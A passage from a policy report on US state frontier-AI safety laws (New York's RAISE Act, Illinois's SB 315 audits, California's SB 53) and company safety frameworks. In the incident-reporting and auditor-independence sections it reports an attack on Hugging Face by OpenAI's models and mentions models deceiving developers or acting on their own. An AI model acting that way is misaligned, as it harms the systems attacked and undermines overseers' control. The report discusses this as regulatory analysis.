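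### Six months of lobbying

New York's procedure gave opponents plenty of time. By custom, the legislature waits for the governor to ask for a passed bill before sending it to her, and she can wait until the end of the year. She can also agree to sign on the condition that the legislature passes changes in a separate bill, called a chapter amendment. MultiState estimated that Hochul had done this with about one bill in seven.

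The AI Alliance (2025), which said it represented the open-source AI community, wrote to legislative leaders two days before the vote. It called the bill's duties unworkable and said they would fall hardest on open-source models. After the vote, the Computer & Communications Industry Association called for a veto, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. The Disruptive Competition Project, which is linked to the association, argued in *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?* (2025) that the bill placed duties only on developers and ignored everyone else involved in putting AI to use. The Chamber of Progress told Hochul that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale" and was not urgent.

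The most active group was the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs. Transformer found that it had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and had spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google ads on the RAISE Act cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than six million times. Some of its Facebook ads gave readers a form letter to send to the governor. Bores claimed that representatives of Andreessen Horowitz were phoning New York's members of Congress, asking them to speak out against the bill.

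By November, the network and the trade group NetChoice were pressing Hochul to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). On 23 November another campaign began running ads claiming the Act would "stifle job growth". The Verge's *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* found that universities were part of this campaign, possibly without realising it.

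Bores had support too, from labor groups, some startups and investors, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Transformer cited polling in which 84% of New Yorkers backed the bill.

### Hochul's rewrite

In December, Hochul sent lawmakers a draft that crossed out the entire text of the RAISE Act and replaced it with SB 53's. Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* attributes this to two people who had seen the document. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* called the new wording "nearly verbatim" SB 53. Hochul's office did not release the draft, but City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) matches the other two accounts on the main point.

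At first, Hochul treated the draft as her best offer, and lawmakers would not accept it. The two sides reached a deal shortly before her deadline, and she signed the June text on 19 December on the understanding that the legislature would replace it. The table compares the main provisions across all three texts.

| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Hochul's December 2025 draft | Final law, March 2026 |
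|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who has the full duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
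| Outside audit | None | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Reporting an incident the company only suspects | Required, if the belief is reasonable | Not required | Required, if the belief is reasonable |
| Reporting stolen model weights | Required if the theft clearly raises the risk of critical harm | Required only after death or injury | Required only after death or injury |

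The June text was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, so its ban seems to have been formally in force for about a week in March 2026, until she signed the replacement.

Hochul's approval memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), said that the June bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". This criticism explains the change to the release ban better than it explains the other changes. Cutting the fine from $30 million to $3 million and replacing a spending test with a revenue test did not make the bill more specific.

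The change in coverage probably makes little difference for now. MultiState expected the June bill to apply to the same five companies that the San Francisco Public Press counted under SB 53. But the revenue test exempts companies that train very large models before earning much revenue, and Transformer gave Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence as a likely example.

One of Lapowsky's sources also complained that Hochul had "let China off the hook". The June bill covered some models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and lawmakers had the Chinese company DeepSeek in mind. The complaint is exaggerated, because a company that used distillation to keep its costs low could have stayed outside the law. A distilled model counted as a frontier model if its computing power cost more than $5 million, but the bill's duties applied only to developers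 that had spent over $100 million in total on frontier models.

### What lawmakers won back

City & State credits the sponsors with restoring the 72-hour deadline, requiring safety plans to describe measures "in detail", and creating an office to supervise developers. The sponsors also won the higher fine for repeat violations.

The 72-hour deadline means New York will learn of incidents sooner than California, but not of more kinds of incident, because the final law copies SB 53's short list of critical safety incidents. The June bill also covered unauthorized use, the failure of important controls, and a model acting on its own, if the event was clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Under the final law, an event like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would count only if it killed or injured someone, caused catastrophic damage, or involved the model deceiving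 its developer in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk.

The change to safety plans is also modest. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe in detail how it "handles" each one. A vague plan will be harder to defend in New York, but the company still chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a LessWrong post, points out that the law leaves the use of outside assessors almost entirely to the developer.

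The new office could matter more. It will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The text published by the New York State Senate forbids a large developer to develop or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a statement with the office and paid a share of the office's costs. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The requirement creates a register rather than a licence, since the text gives the office no power to reject a company because its models are unsafe.

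The office can also write rules. It may consider requiring more reports or publications, such as further information after an incident, and may require companies to send it their frameworks. New York could therefore demand more disclosure without passing another law, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. It would be hard, though, to justify a release ban under a power to improve transparency. The office must also review every incident report from a developer and publish a yearly report from 2028.

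The sponsors' statement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), lists these gains over California's law but omits the ways New York's law is weaker. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. It also drops the June bill's provisions for court orders to stop a violation and for the Attorney General to see unredacted safety plans.

Copying SB 53 improved the RAISE Act in a few ways. It added public reports on new models, summaries of the risks from internal use, the lower casualty threshold and an explicit duty for companies to comply with their own frameworks. New York also adopted California's finding that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. Like the June bill, the final law makes that practice mandatory, but it omits the bill's limits on what companies could release.

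### What OpenAI and Anthropic said

Bores gave the leading AI companies a draft in the autumn of 2024 and another that December. He told Transformer that some groups offered "very substantive engagement", while others, particularly California venture capital firms, declined to suggest changes and later spent money to defeat the bill.

Anthropic had no official position on the bill when it passed, according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*, but its co-founder Jack Clark criticised the bill on X. Clark thought some key definitions were too broad or unclear, especially that of a safety incident. He considered the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents very short and worried that the state could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations. He wanted state laws to focus narrowly on transparency.

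Clark also said the bill was a real risk to smaller companies. This is hard to reconcile with the text, which applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models. A well-funded startup with no revenue could have met that threshold, but it would not have been small in the ordinary sense.

The final law addresses most of Clark's complaints. It defines incidents more narrowly, sets much lower fines and focuses on disclosure, but it keeps the 72-hour deadline. There is no public evidence that Anthropic asked Hochul for any of the changes.

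OpenAI seems to have made no public statement about the June bill. Axios reported that unnamed AI companies and startups had been urging major changes to the bill and suggesting that it follow SB 53 more closely.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law once it resembled California's. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that OpenAI's Chris Lehane still preferred a single federal standard but called the combination of the two states' laws "a big step in the right direction". Anthropic's head of external affairs, Sarah Heck, welcomed having transparency laws in two of the largest states, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. The companies had little to lose by supporting the law, because both already had to meet nearly the same requirements in California. Two matching laws also spared them the patchwork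 that OpenAI had warned Newsom about.

### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

Bores was also running for Congress in a Manhattan district. In November 2025, the super PAC Leading the Future said it would campaign against him. It called the RAISE Act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the AI race. Its first attack ad appeared the same week as Hochul's rewrite, more than six months before the primary.

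Because of the timing, some thought the ad was also aimed at Hochul. "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her," one of Lapowsky's sources said. Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, replied that donations had no effect on government decisions. Bores had recently raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign, so she faced financial pressure from both sides. President Trump was also about to sign an order against state AI laws, which gave Hochul a separate reason to avoid standing out. The timing is suggestive, but nobody has shown that the ad changed her mind.

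By June 2026, Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against Bores through a subsidiary, the Associated Press reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Its donors included Marc Andreessen, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. The group said it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead.

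The report names Brockman as a donor but does not name OpenAI. Lehane stated the company's public position when he praised the final law. Brockman's donation does not prove that OpenAI opposed the bill, though Bores and his supporters could reasonably doubt that the company's president and its policy staff want different things.

Anthropic was more directly involved. Political groups that it partly funded spent more than $10 million supporting Bores, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million. The groups had other donors, so Anthropic's share of their spending is unclear. A year earlier, one of Anthropic's founders had criticised the bill that made Bores a target.

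Bores lost to Micah Lasher, according to CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026). Lasher is listed second, after Bores, among the Assembly members who introduced the RAISE Act, so the result is poor evidence that voters rejected the law. It may still discourage other politicians. Bores had warned that the spending would deter state lawmakers and members of Congress from regulating the industry, and the prospect of millions of dollars in attack ads may deter them even though the winner also sponsored the law.

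### Whether SB 53 became a ceiling

One person who had seen Hochul's draft told Lapowsky that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would "suddenly become the ceiling". Much of the evidence supports that view. Hochul started from California's text, and lawmakers restored none of the provisions that would have limited which models a company could release. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

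Hochul's draft went beyond what the local industry group, Tech:NYC, had asked for. Lapowsky's sources said the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, but the draft did not reflect those preferences. Matching California seems to have been a goal in itself, not only a way to satisfy lobbyists.

On a more favorable reading, SB 53 gave New York a bill that could become law. The legislature had already passed a stronger bill, so the obstacle was the governor. She had let another contested bill, a ban on non-compete agreements, wait until late December 2023 and then vetoed it. SB 53 gave her a text that the governor of California, the country's main AI state, had already signed, and she could present the result as a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued in February that by aligning its law with California's, New York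 had weakened the case for federal intervention against a patchwork of state laws.

But Transformer had reported in October that insiders thought an outright veto unlikely, especially once SB 53 had become law. If they were right, California's example helped to secure Hochul's signature and also reduced what she had to concede in exchange for it. Without that example, she might have vetoed the June bill or negotiated a weaker release ban instead of deleting it, but the record does not show which she would have done.

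New York therefore went no further than SB 53 in directly limiting what developers may do, but it did go further on reporting and supervision. Bores had some reason to say that New York had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling". Illinois has since gone further than both California and New York by requiring outside audits.

The large developers already had to obey SB 53, and one of Lapowsky's sources suggested that there was little difference between signing Hochul's draft and vetoing the bill. That was nearly true of the draft, but it is less true of the final law, which has its own regulator and requires faster reports. Even the parts copied from SB 53 have some value, because they would remain in force if California repealed its law or a court struck it down. New York's law applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. The Future of Privacy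 Forum thinks this limit, which SB 53 lacks, may make the law more likely to survive a claim that it interferes with trade between states.

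## Illinois's SB 315 and mandatory outside audits

Illinois is the first state to require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Lawmakers in California and New York removed similar audit requirements from their bills in 2025. The rest of SB 315 follows those two states' laws closely, so the audit is the main new burden for a company that already complies with both.

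### What Illinois copied

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes most of its text from SB 53. It keeps California's main definitions, including the short list of critical safety incidents, and requires the same frameworks, reports on new models and summaries of the risks from internal use.

Illinois copied New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, its annual disclosure statement, the fees that pay for supervision, and the maximum fine of $3 million for repeat violations. It did not copy New York's power to make new disclosure rules, so the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, which administers the Act, can only recommend changes.

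Illinois protects more whistleblowers than California does. SB 315 repeats California's protections for employees who work on safety incidents, but Illinois's general Whistleblower Act already covers any employee who in good faith reports a substantial danger to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law. SB 315 also protects good-faith reports of violations of SB 315 itself.

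Like California, Illinois lets developers meet state requirements by following a designated federal rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the federal rule must require independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois. A federal standard that required only disclosure would therefore not exempt a company from the audit, unless Congress overrode the state law.

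### How the audit works

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor needs no licence but must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which the Act does not define.

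The auditor checks whether the company has complied with Section 10 of the Act. That section requires the company to follow its own framework, so the audit covers the company's rules as well as part of the law. The audit also covers the reports on new models, the summaries of internal risk, the limits on redactions and the ban on misleading statements. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of everything the Act requires, but the rules on reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and filing disclosure statements are in other sections.

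The company must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require the auditor to read documents on its premises without making copies or taking notes. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but they could make it hard for an auditor to support a finding that the company disputes.

In the report, the auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. The auditor lists the people who did the work, their conflicts of interest, the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed, and the lead auditor signs the report.

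Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Agency and the Attorney General. The Act gives neither of them a right to demand the full version. The company must keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so a court might be able to order its release in a lawsuit.

A company that doesn't get an audit can be fined. An unfavourable audit report carries no penalty of its own, but the Attorney General can sue if the report shows that the company broke its framework. California's Attorney General has no such regular source of evidence.

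The audit does not test whether a framework is good enough. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, said that a company could keep all its promises, have the auditor confirm it, and still release something risky (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Wisor wanted outsiders to judge a model's risks and whether it was ready for release.

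### When the duties begin

According to the statute, the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and only the duties concerning frameworks and audits start later, in 2028. Dougherty instead gives 1 January 2028 as the law's effective date, and the Daily Herald reports that lawmakers moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Reports on new models, incident reports, summaries of internal risk, whistleblower protections, disclosure statements and fees |
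| 1 January 2028 | The duties to publish and follow a framework, and to hire an auditor every year |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the state's first annual report |

A company that first qualifies as a large frontier developer after the end of 2027 has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later. The delay for frameworks matters less because SB 53 already requires the same companies to have them.

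### Whether audits were already a practice

By mid-2026 outsiders were regularly testing the leading developers' models but rarely auditing the companies themselves. The EU Code of Practice required outside testing but no audit, and METR's list of common elements had no separate entry for one. Some companies promised very little outside review. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes one such clause, "we may also solicit external expert input", as an example of a promise that nobody could audit.

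Anthropic came closest to what Illinois now requires. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. That review went further than Illinois requires, because METR assessed Anthropic's reasoning about the risk, while an Illinois auditor need only check compliance.

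SB 315 therefore went well beyond common practice, though it resembled a promise Anthropic had made. It required the same of Anthropic's rivals and added a duty to publish the findings, rules on auditors' independence and a fine.

Lawmakers probably did not get the idea from Anthropic. California's legislature passed SB 1047, with its annual audit requirement, in August 2024, before Anthropic made its promise. In February 2025, Daniel Didech, who later sponsored SB 315 in the House, introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), which would have required a yearly outside audit of whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol. The audit requirement in SB 315 seems to have come from these earlier bills, with at most some influence from company policies.

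### The rival bills of spring 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic backed competing bills before they both supported SB 315. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*).

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have shielded a developer from liability for a disaster that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion of damage, unless the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was merely careless would still have been protected. The protection covered harm from weapons of mass destruction and from models that acted largely on their own. To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report.

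SB 3444 also let a developer with a similar protocol qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU Code or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI had asked California for a similar form of deemed compliance, but not for protection from liability.

An OpenAI spokesperson defended the bill's approach as a way to reduce serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. Two law professors whom Munis interviewed disagreed. Anat Lior of Drexel University said a company's state of mind does not usually matter legally when its activities are highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give a company near-total protection in exchange for weak requirements.

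Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, said that good transparency legislation should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This was consistent with Anthropic's 2024 request that California keep some liability in SB 1047.

OpenAI later backed away from SB 3444. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, called the company's blanket support an oversight and said it had never supported the liability shield. That is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which made publishing safety plans the condition for receiving the shield, not a standalone requirement. Without the shield, little of the bill would have remained.

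Anthropic supported SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which was stricter than SB 315 in several ways:

- It would have banned a large developer from using or releasing a model that posed "unreasonable catastrophic risk".
- The auditor would have identified any part of a safety plan that was too unclear to check.
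- The auditor would also have judged whether the company's redactions were reasonable, and the Attorney General could have read the full report.
- Companies would have had to report every theft of model weights, whether or not it had hurt anyone.

The ban resembled the one Governor Hochul had removed from New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic was backing the bill that contained it in April 2026, two months after dropping its own pause commitment. Anthropic may not have wanted every clause, but it was at least willing to accept a legal limit on releases that would also have applied to its rivals. It then supported SB 315, which has no such limit.

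### How SB 315 passed

Mary Edly-Allen, a Democratic state senator, filed the first AI amendment to SB 315 on 11 May 2026. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May and the House by 110 to 0 on 27 May. The five senators who voted against it were Republicans.

The audit was the most contested part of the bill. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, complained in committee that nothing in the text would stop "my next-door neighbor" from acting as an auditor. Lawmakers then specified who could conduct the audits, what the report must contain and how companies could protect confidential information. They also postponed them to 2028. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, attributes the amendments to requests from the state agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, but does not say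 who asked for which change. Curran later became a co-sponsor.

Anthropic says it was the first AI lab to support the bill, according to WIRED. OpenAI mainly argued that the bill would help make rules uniform across states. In a statement quoted in Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026), OpenAI vice president Ann O'Leary said that laws in Illinois, California and New York were helping to create a "de facto nationwide approach" while Congress did nothing. Lawmakers estimated that the three states made up about 40% of the American AI market.

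OpenAI accepted the audit even though neither of the other states required one, so a desire for uniform laws does not explain its decision. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which had campaigned against the RAISE Act, complained that the audit requirement broke an understanding that all three states would follow the same framework. OpenAI may have considered SB 315 an acceptable alternative to SB 3261, a stricter bill that included a ban on risky releases.

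Kudon also called the audit too expensive for startups with few or no lawyers. The requirement applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so few startups would have to pay for an audit soon. Kudon replied that $500 million is not much money in a fast-growing industry. A company of that size can afford lawyers, though the industry's growth may be a good reason to raise the threshold later.

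### Whether anyone can do the audits

TechNet made the more serious objection. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told senators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards, certifications or clear rules. In NetChoice's written testimony to the House, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) said that the "generally accepted auditing standards" the bill relied on did not exist for frontier AI, and that companies could be fined for failing to do the impossible. Bos asked lawmakers to remove the audit requirement, or at least delay it until a study showed that qualified auditors and standards were available. After the vote, NetChoice repeated the argument to Pritzker in *VETO Letter SB 315* (2026).

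Part of the NetChoice testimony was about the wrong bill. Bos criticised a ban on models that pose unreasonable risk and a rule about causing children emotional distress, both of which were in SB 3261 but not in the version of SB 315 before the House.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights responds to the objection to the audit itself by arguing that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that a legal duty will encourage people to develop the missing expertise. It also points out that the audit is modest, because the auditor does not have to decide how safe a model is.

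Auditors should be able to do much of this work without a new science of AI safety. They can check whether a company ran a test on time, published a report or gave a named executive the promised authority. Anthropic's late evaluations in 2024 would have been easy to detect. Compliance is harder to judge when a framework contains words such as "appropriate" or "may consider". TechNet is right that the auditor must then make a subjective judgment, but companies choose the wording of their own frameworks.

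SB 315 does little to discourage such wording, because it omits SB 3261's rule on unclear promises. A company with a vague framework may get a favourable report more easily than one with precise promises. The Act also does not assign anyone to write the auditing standards. The NYU centre suggests that the Agency publish non-binding guidance, which would help auditors agree on methods but could not force a company to write a clearer framework.

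California has since begun to build some of the institutions that TechNet said were missing. Newsom signed two laws on the subject in September 2026. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), one of them requires the state's Government Operations Agency to take steps by 1 January 2028 to select and regulate "independent verification organizations", bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards. An early draft would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if such a body had certified its model, but lawmakers removed that protection from liability.

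The other law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company if a financial or business relationship would likely impair the auditor's independence. The state can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register.

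Neither law requires a frontier developer to be audited. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls SB 813's framework voluntary. SB 53 still has no audit requirement, although a separate new law requires child safety audits of companion chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). It is unclear whether AB 1405 applies to an audit under Illinois law. A 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a draft that covered any audit required by "any state statute", but the final definition may differ.

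These laws weaken TechNet's claim that the institutions do not exist, but the institutions will not be ready in time for the first Illinois audits. The register may open a year after the audit duty begins, and the working groups may still be developing standards when companies have to hire their first auditors. Those auditors will probably have to choose their own methods, but Illinois requires them to disclose what they choose, which should at least let others compare and criticise the methods.

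Auditors' independence may be harder to secure than their expertise. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, by Senator Jerry McNerney's office. An Illinois audit should need less computing power, because much of the work is reading documents and interviewing staff. But few organisations have the required expertise, and those that do may already depend on the developers for money or access to models. The Act bans a "financial interest" between auditor and developer but does not specify whether free credits or other paid work would count.

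## SB 53's first year in force and Anthropic's revised policy

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a year before New York's law and most of Illinois's. Its first year is therefore the only American evidence of what companies do once the law requires a safety framework. The five companies that the San Francisco Public Press expected it to cover were all on METR's December 2025 list of developers with published policies, and they expanded those policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also each wrote a second document to satisfy the law and kept their older policy as a voluntary one.

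### What the five companies published

| Company | Framework before the law | Change since Newsom signed the law |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023 | A separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, then a heavily revised voluntary policy |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, since 2023 | A separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, alongside the older policy |
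| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, since 2024 | A new version with stricter security, and no separate document |
| Meta | A framework with all nine of METR's common elements | A fuller framework |
| xAI | A framework that lacked three of the nine elements | A fuller framework |

OpenAI published a new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI designates it as both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU Code of Practice. The document covers the Code's four compulsory risks, including harmful manipulation, which company frameworks had often left out. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no risk tiers for it.

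SB 53 does not require a company to withhold a dangerous model, but the EU Code does. OpenAI uses one framework for both laws. It says there that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. Since SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow its framework, California's Attorney General can now enforce a version of the European rule for as long as OpenAI keeps that sentence. The promise is loose because OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable. The promise about outside experts is even looser, since OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain" their input.

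Google kept a single document. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary in the newsletter Frontier Risk, praises the new version for raising the level of protection expected against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, including criminal ones, and for explaining more clearly when Google reassesses an updated model. If this is also Google's framework under SB 53, as it seems to be, everything Google promises in it is legally binding, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can keep their more ambitious promises in a separate document that the law does not enforce.

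The new documents also offer limited evidence of who influenced whom. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists Anthropic's announcement of its compliance framework among its references, next to material from METR, OpenAI and the British government. Google's staff had evidently read the announcement, but the reference does not show that it changed any of Google's rules. OpenAI credits METR with first proposing responsible scaling policies and does not mention Anthropic's.

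The best available assessment of the frameworks' quality, published by the Future of Life Institute in July 2026, is lukewarm. The institute wrote that the five companies' fuller frameworks still had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who makes decisions. SB 53 requires neither numerical thresholds nor audits. The institute linked the updates to both American and European deadlines, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to SB 53.

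### Anthropic's two policies

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. According to Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It also explains how the company sorts models into tiers, protects their weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic uses it to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and describes what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law.

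Anthropic's voluntary policy is in some respects narrower than SB 53. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "catastrophic risk" means roughly a threat to human existence or the destabilization of global systems, while SB 53's definition starts at a far smaller scale of harm. The February 2026 revision also removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy, along with references to cyber operations, which had been under assessment but were never a formal category. SB 53 still requires Anthropic to address all three in its compliance framework.

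In other respects the voluntary policy requires more. Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with an overall judgment of how dangerous its models are and its reasons for continuing to develop and release them. Williams and Freund of GovAI point out that these reports contain roughly the information that SB 53 requires companies to send to the state every quarter. The state keeps the summaries it receives confidential, while Anthropic publishes its reports with some redactions.

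When Anthropic published the compliance framework, it argued that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improve or competition grows. Two months later, it publicly abandoned its best-known commitment.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (24 February 2026) drops the pause commitment. Anthropic's main reason is that the danger from AI depends on what every leading developer does. It argues that if it stopped and its rivals carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company admits that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

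Anthropic gives two further reasons. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. Some of the safeguards it expected to need later may also be impossible for one company to build. It cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

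Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could have meant costly safeguards or even a pause. Removing that penalty should make the company more willing to admit that a model is dangerous. It also makes the admission less useful, since Anthropic can now publicly report that the risk is high and release the model anyway.

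The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own commitments are fairly modest. They include keeping the protections against chemical and biological misuse that it has had in place since May 2025, such as filters on prompts and responses. Anthropic had previously committed to protect the weights of more capable models more strongly against theft by states, but it now only recommends this for the industry.

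The revised policy changes how the race to the top is supposed to work. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict requirements and could relax them if competitors did not match them. Now it starts with weaker requirements and will adopt stricter ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival whose safeguards are demonstrably more effective at a similar cost. Williams and Freund welcome that promise as support for a race to the top. It could spread a good idea quickly, but if every developer adopted the same policy, each could wait for another to go first.

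Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals on which it will grade itself. One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for security threats and worrying behavior by staff or models. By 2026 the law had gained influence over company policy, which was itself influencing the law less than before. Anthropic says, for example, that it borrowed the idea of public, unenforced goals from the transparency laws it had been advocating.

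Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later accepted most of it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, falling behind its rivals. It could keep the promise and rely on the exception for reckless competitors, which would tempt it to understate the extra risk from its own models. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they thought was the most honest choice. They were also less worried than other critics because they had never thought a pause was likely.

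They still objected that, without the pause commitment, Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They thought the company had let people believe the commitment was firmer than it was, and that some had lost trust in Anthropic as a result. They also thought other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding Risk Reports. Their final objection was that Anthropic would be judging its own progress, because version 3.0 requires outside review of the reports only for extremely capable models, and then only if the company has significantly redacted a report. The Future of Life Institute was more critical and urged Anthropic to reverse part of the revision.

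The criticism most relevant to legislation comes from Williams and Freund, who argue that if Anthropic cannot act safely unless its rivals do, it should, to be consistent, push harder for laws that bind them all. Anthropic accepts the premise. Its current policy says its industry recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the leading developers and decided whether each one's safety case was good enough, a power SB 53 does not give anyone.

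### Three ways to drop a safeguard

Suppose a large developer filters out requests for help with biological weapons and has promised to do so in both its voluntary policy and its compliance framework.

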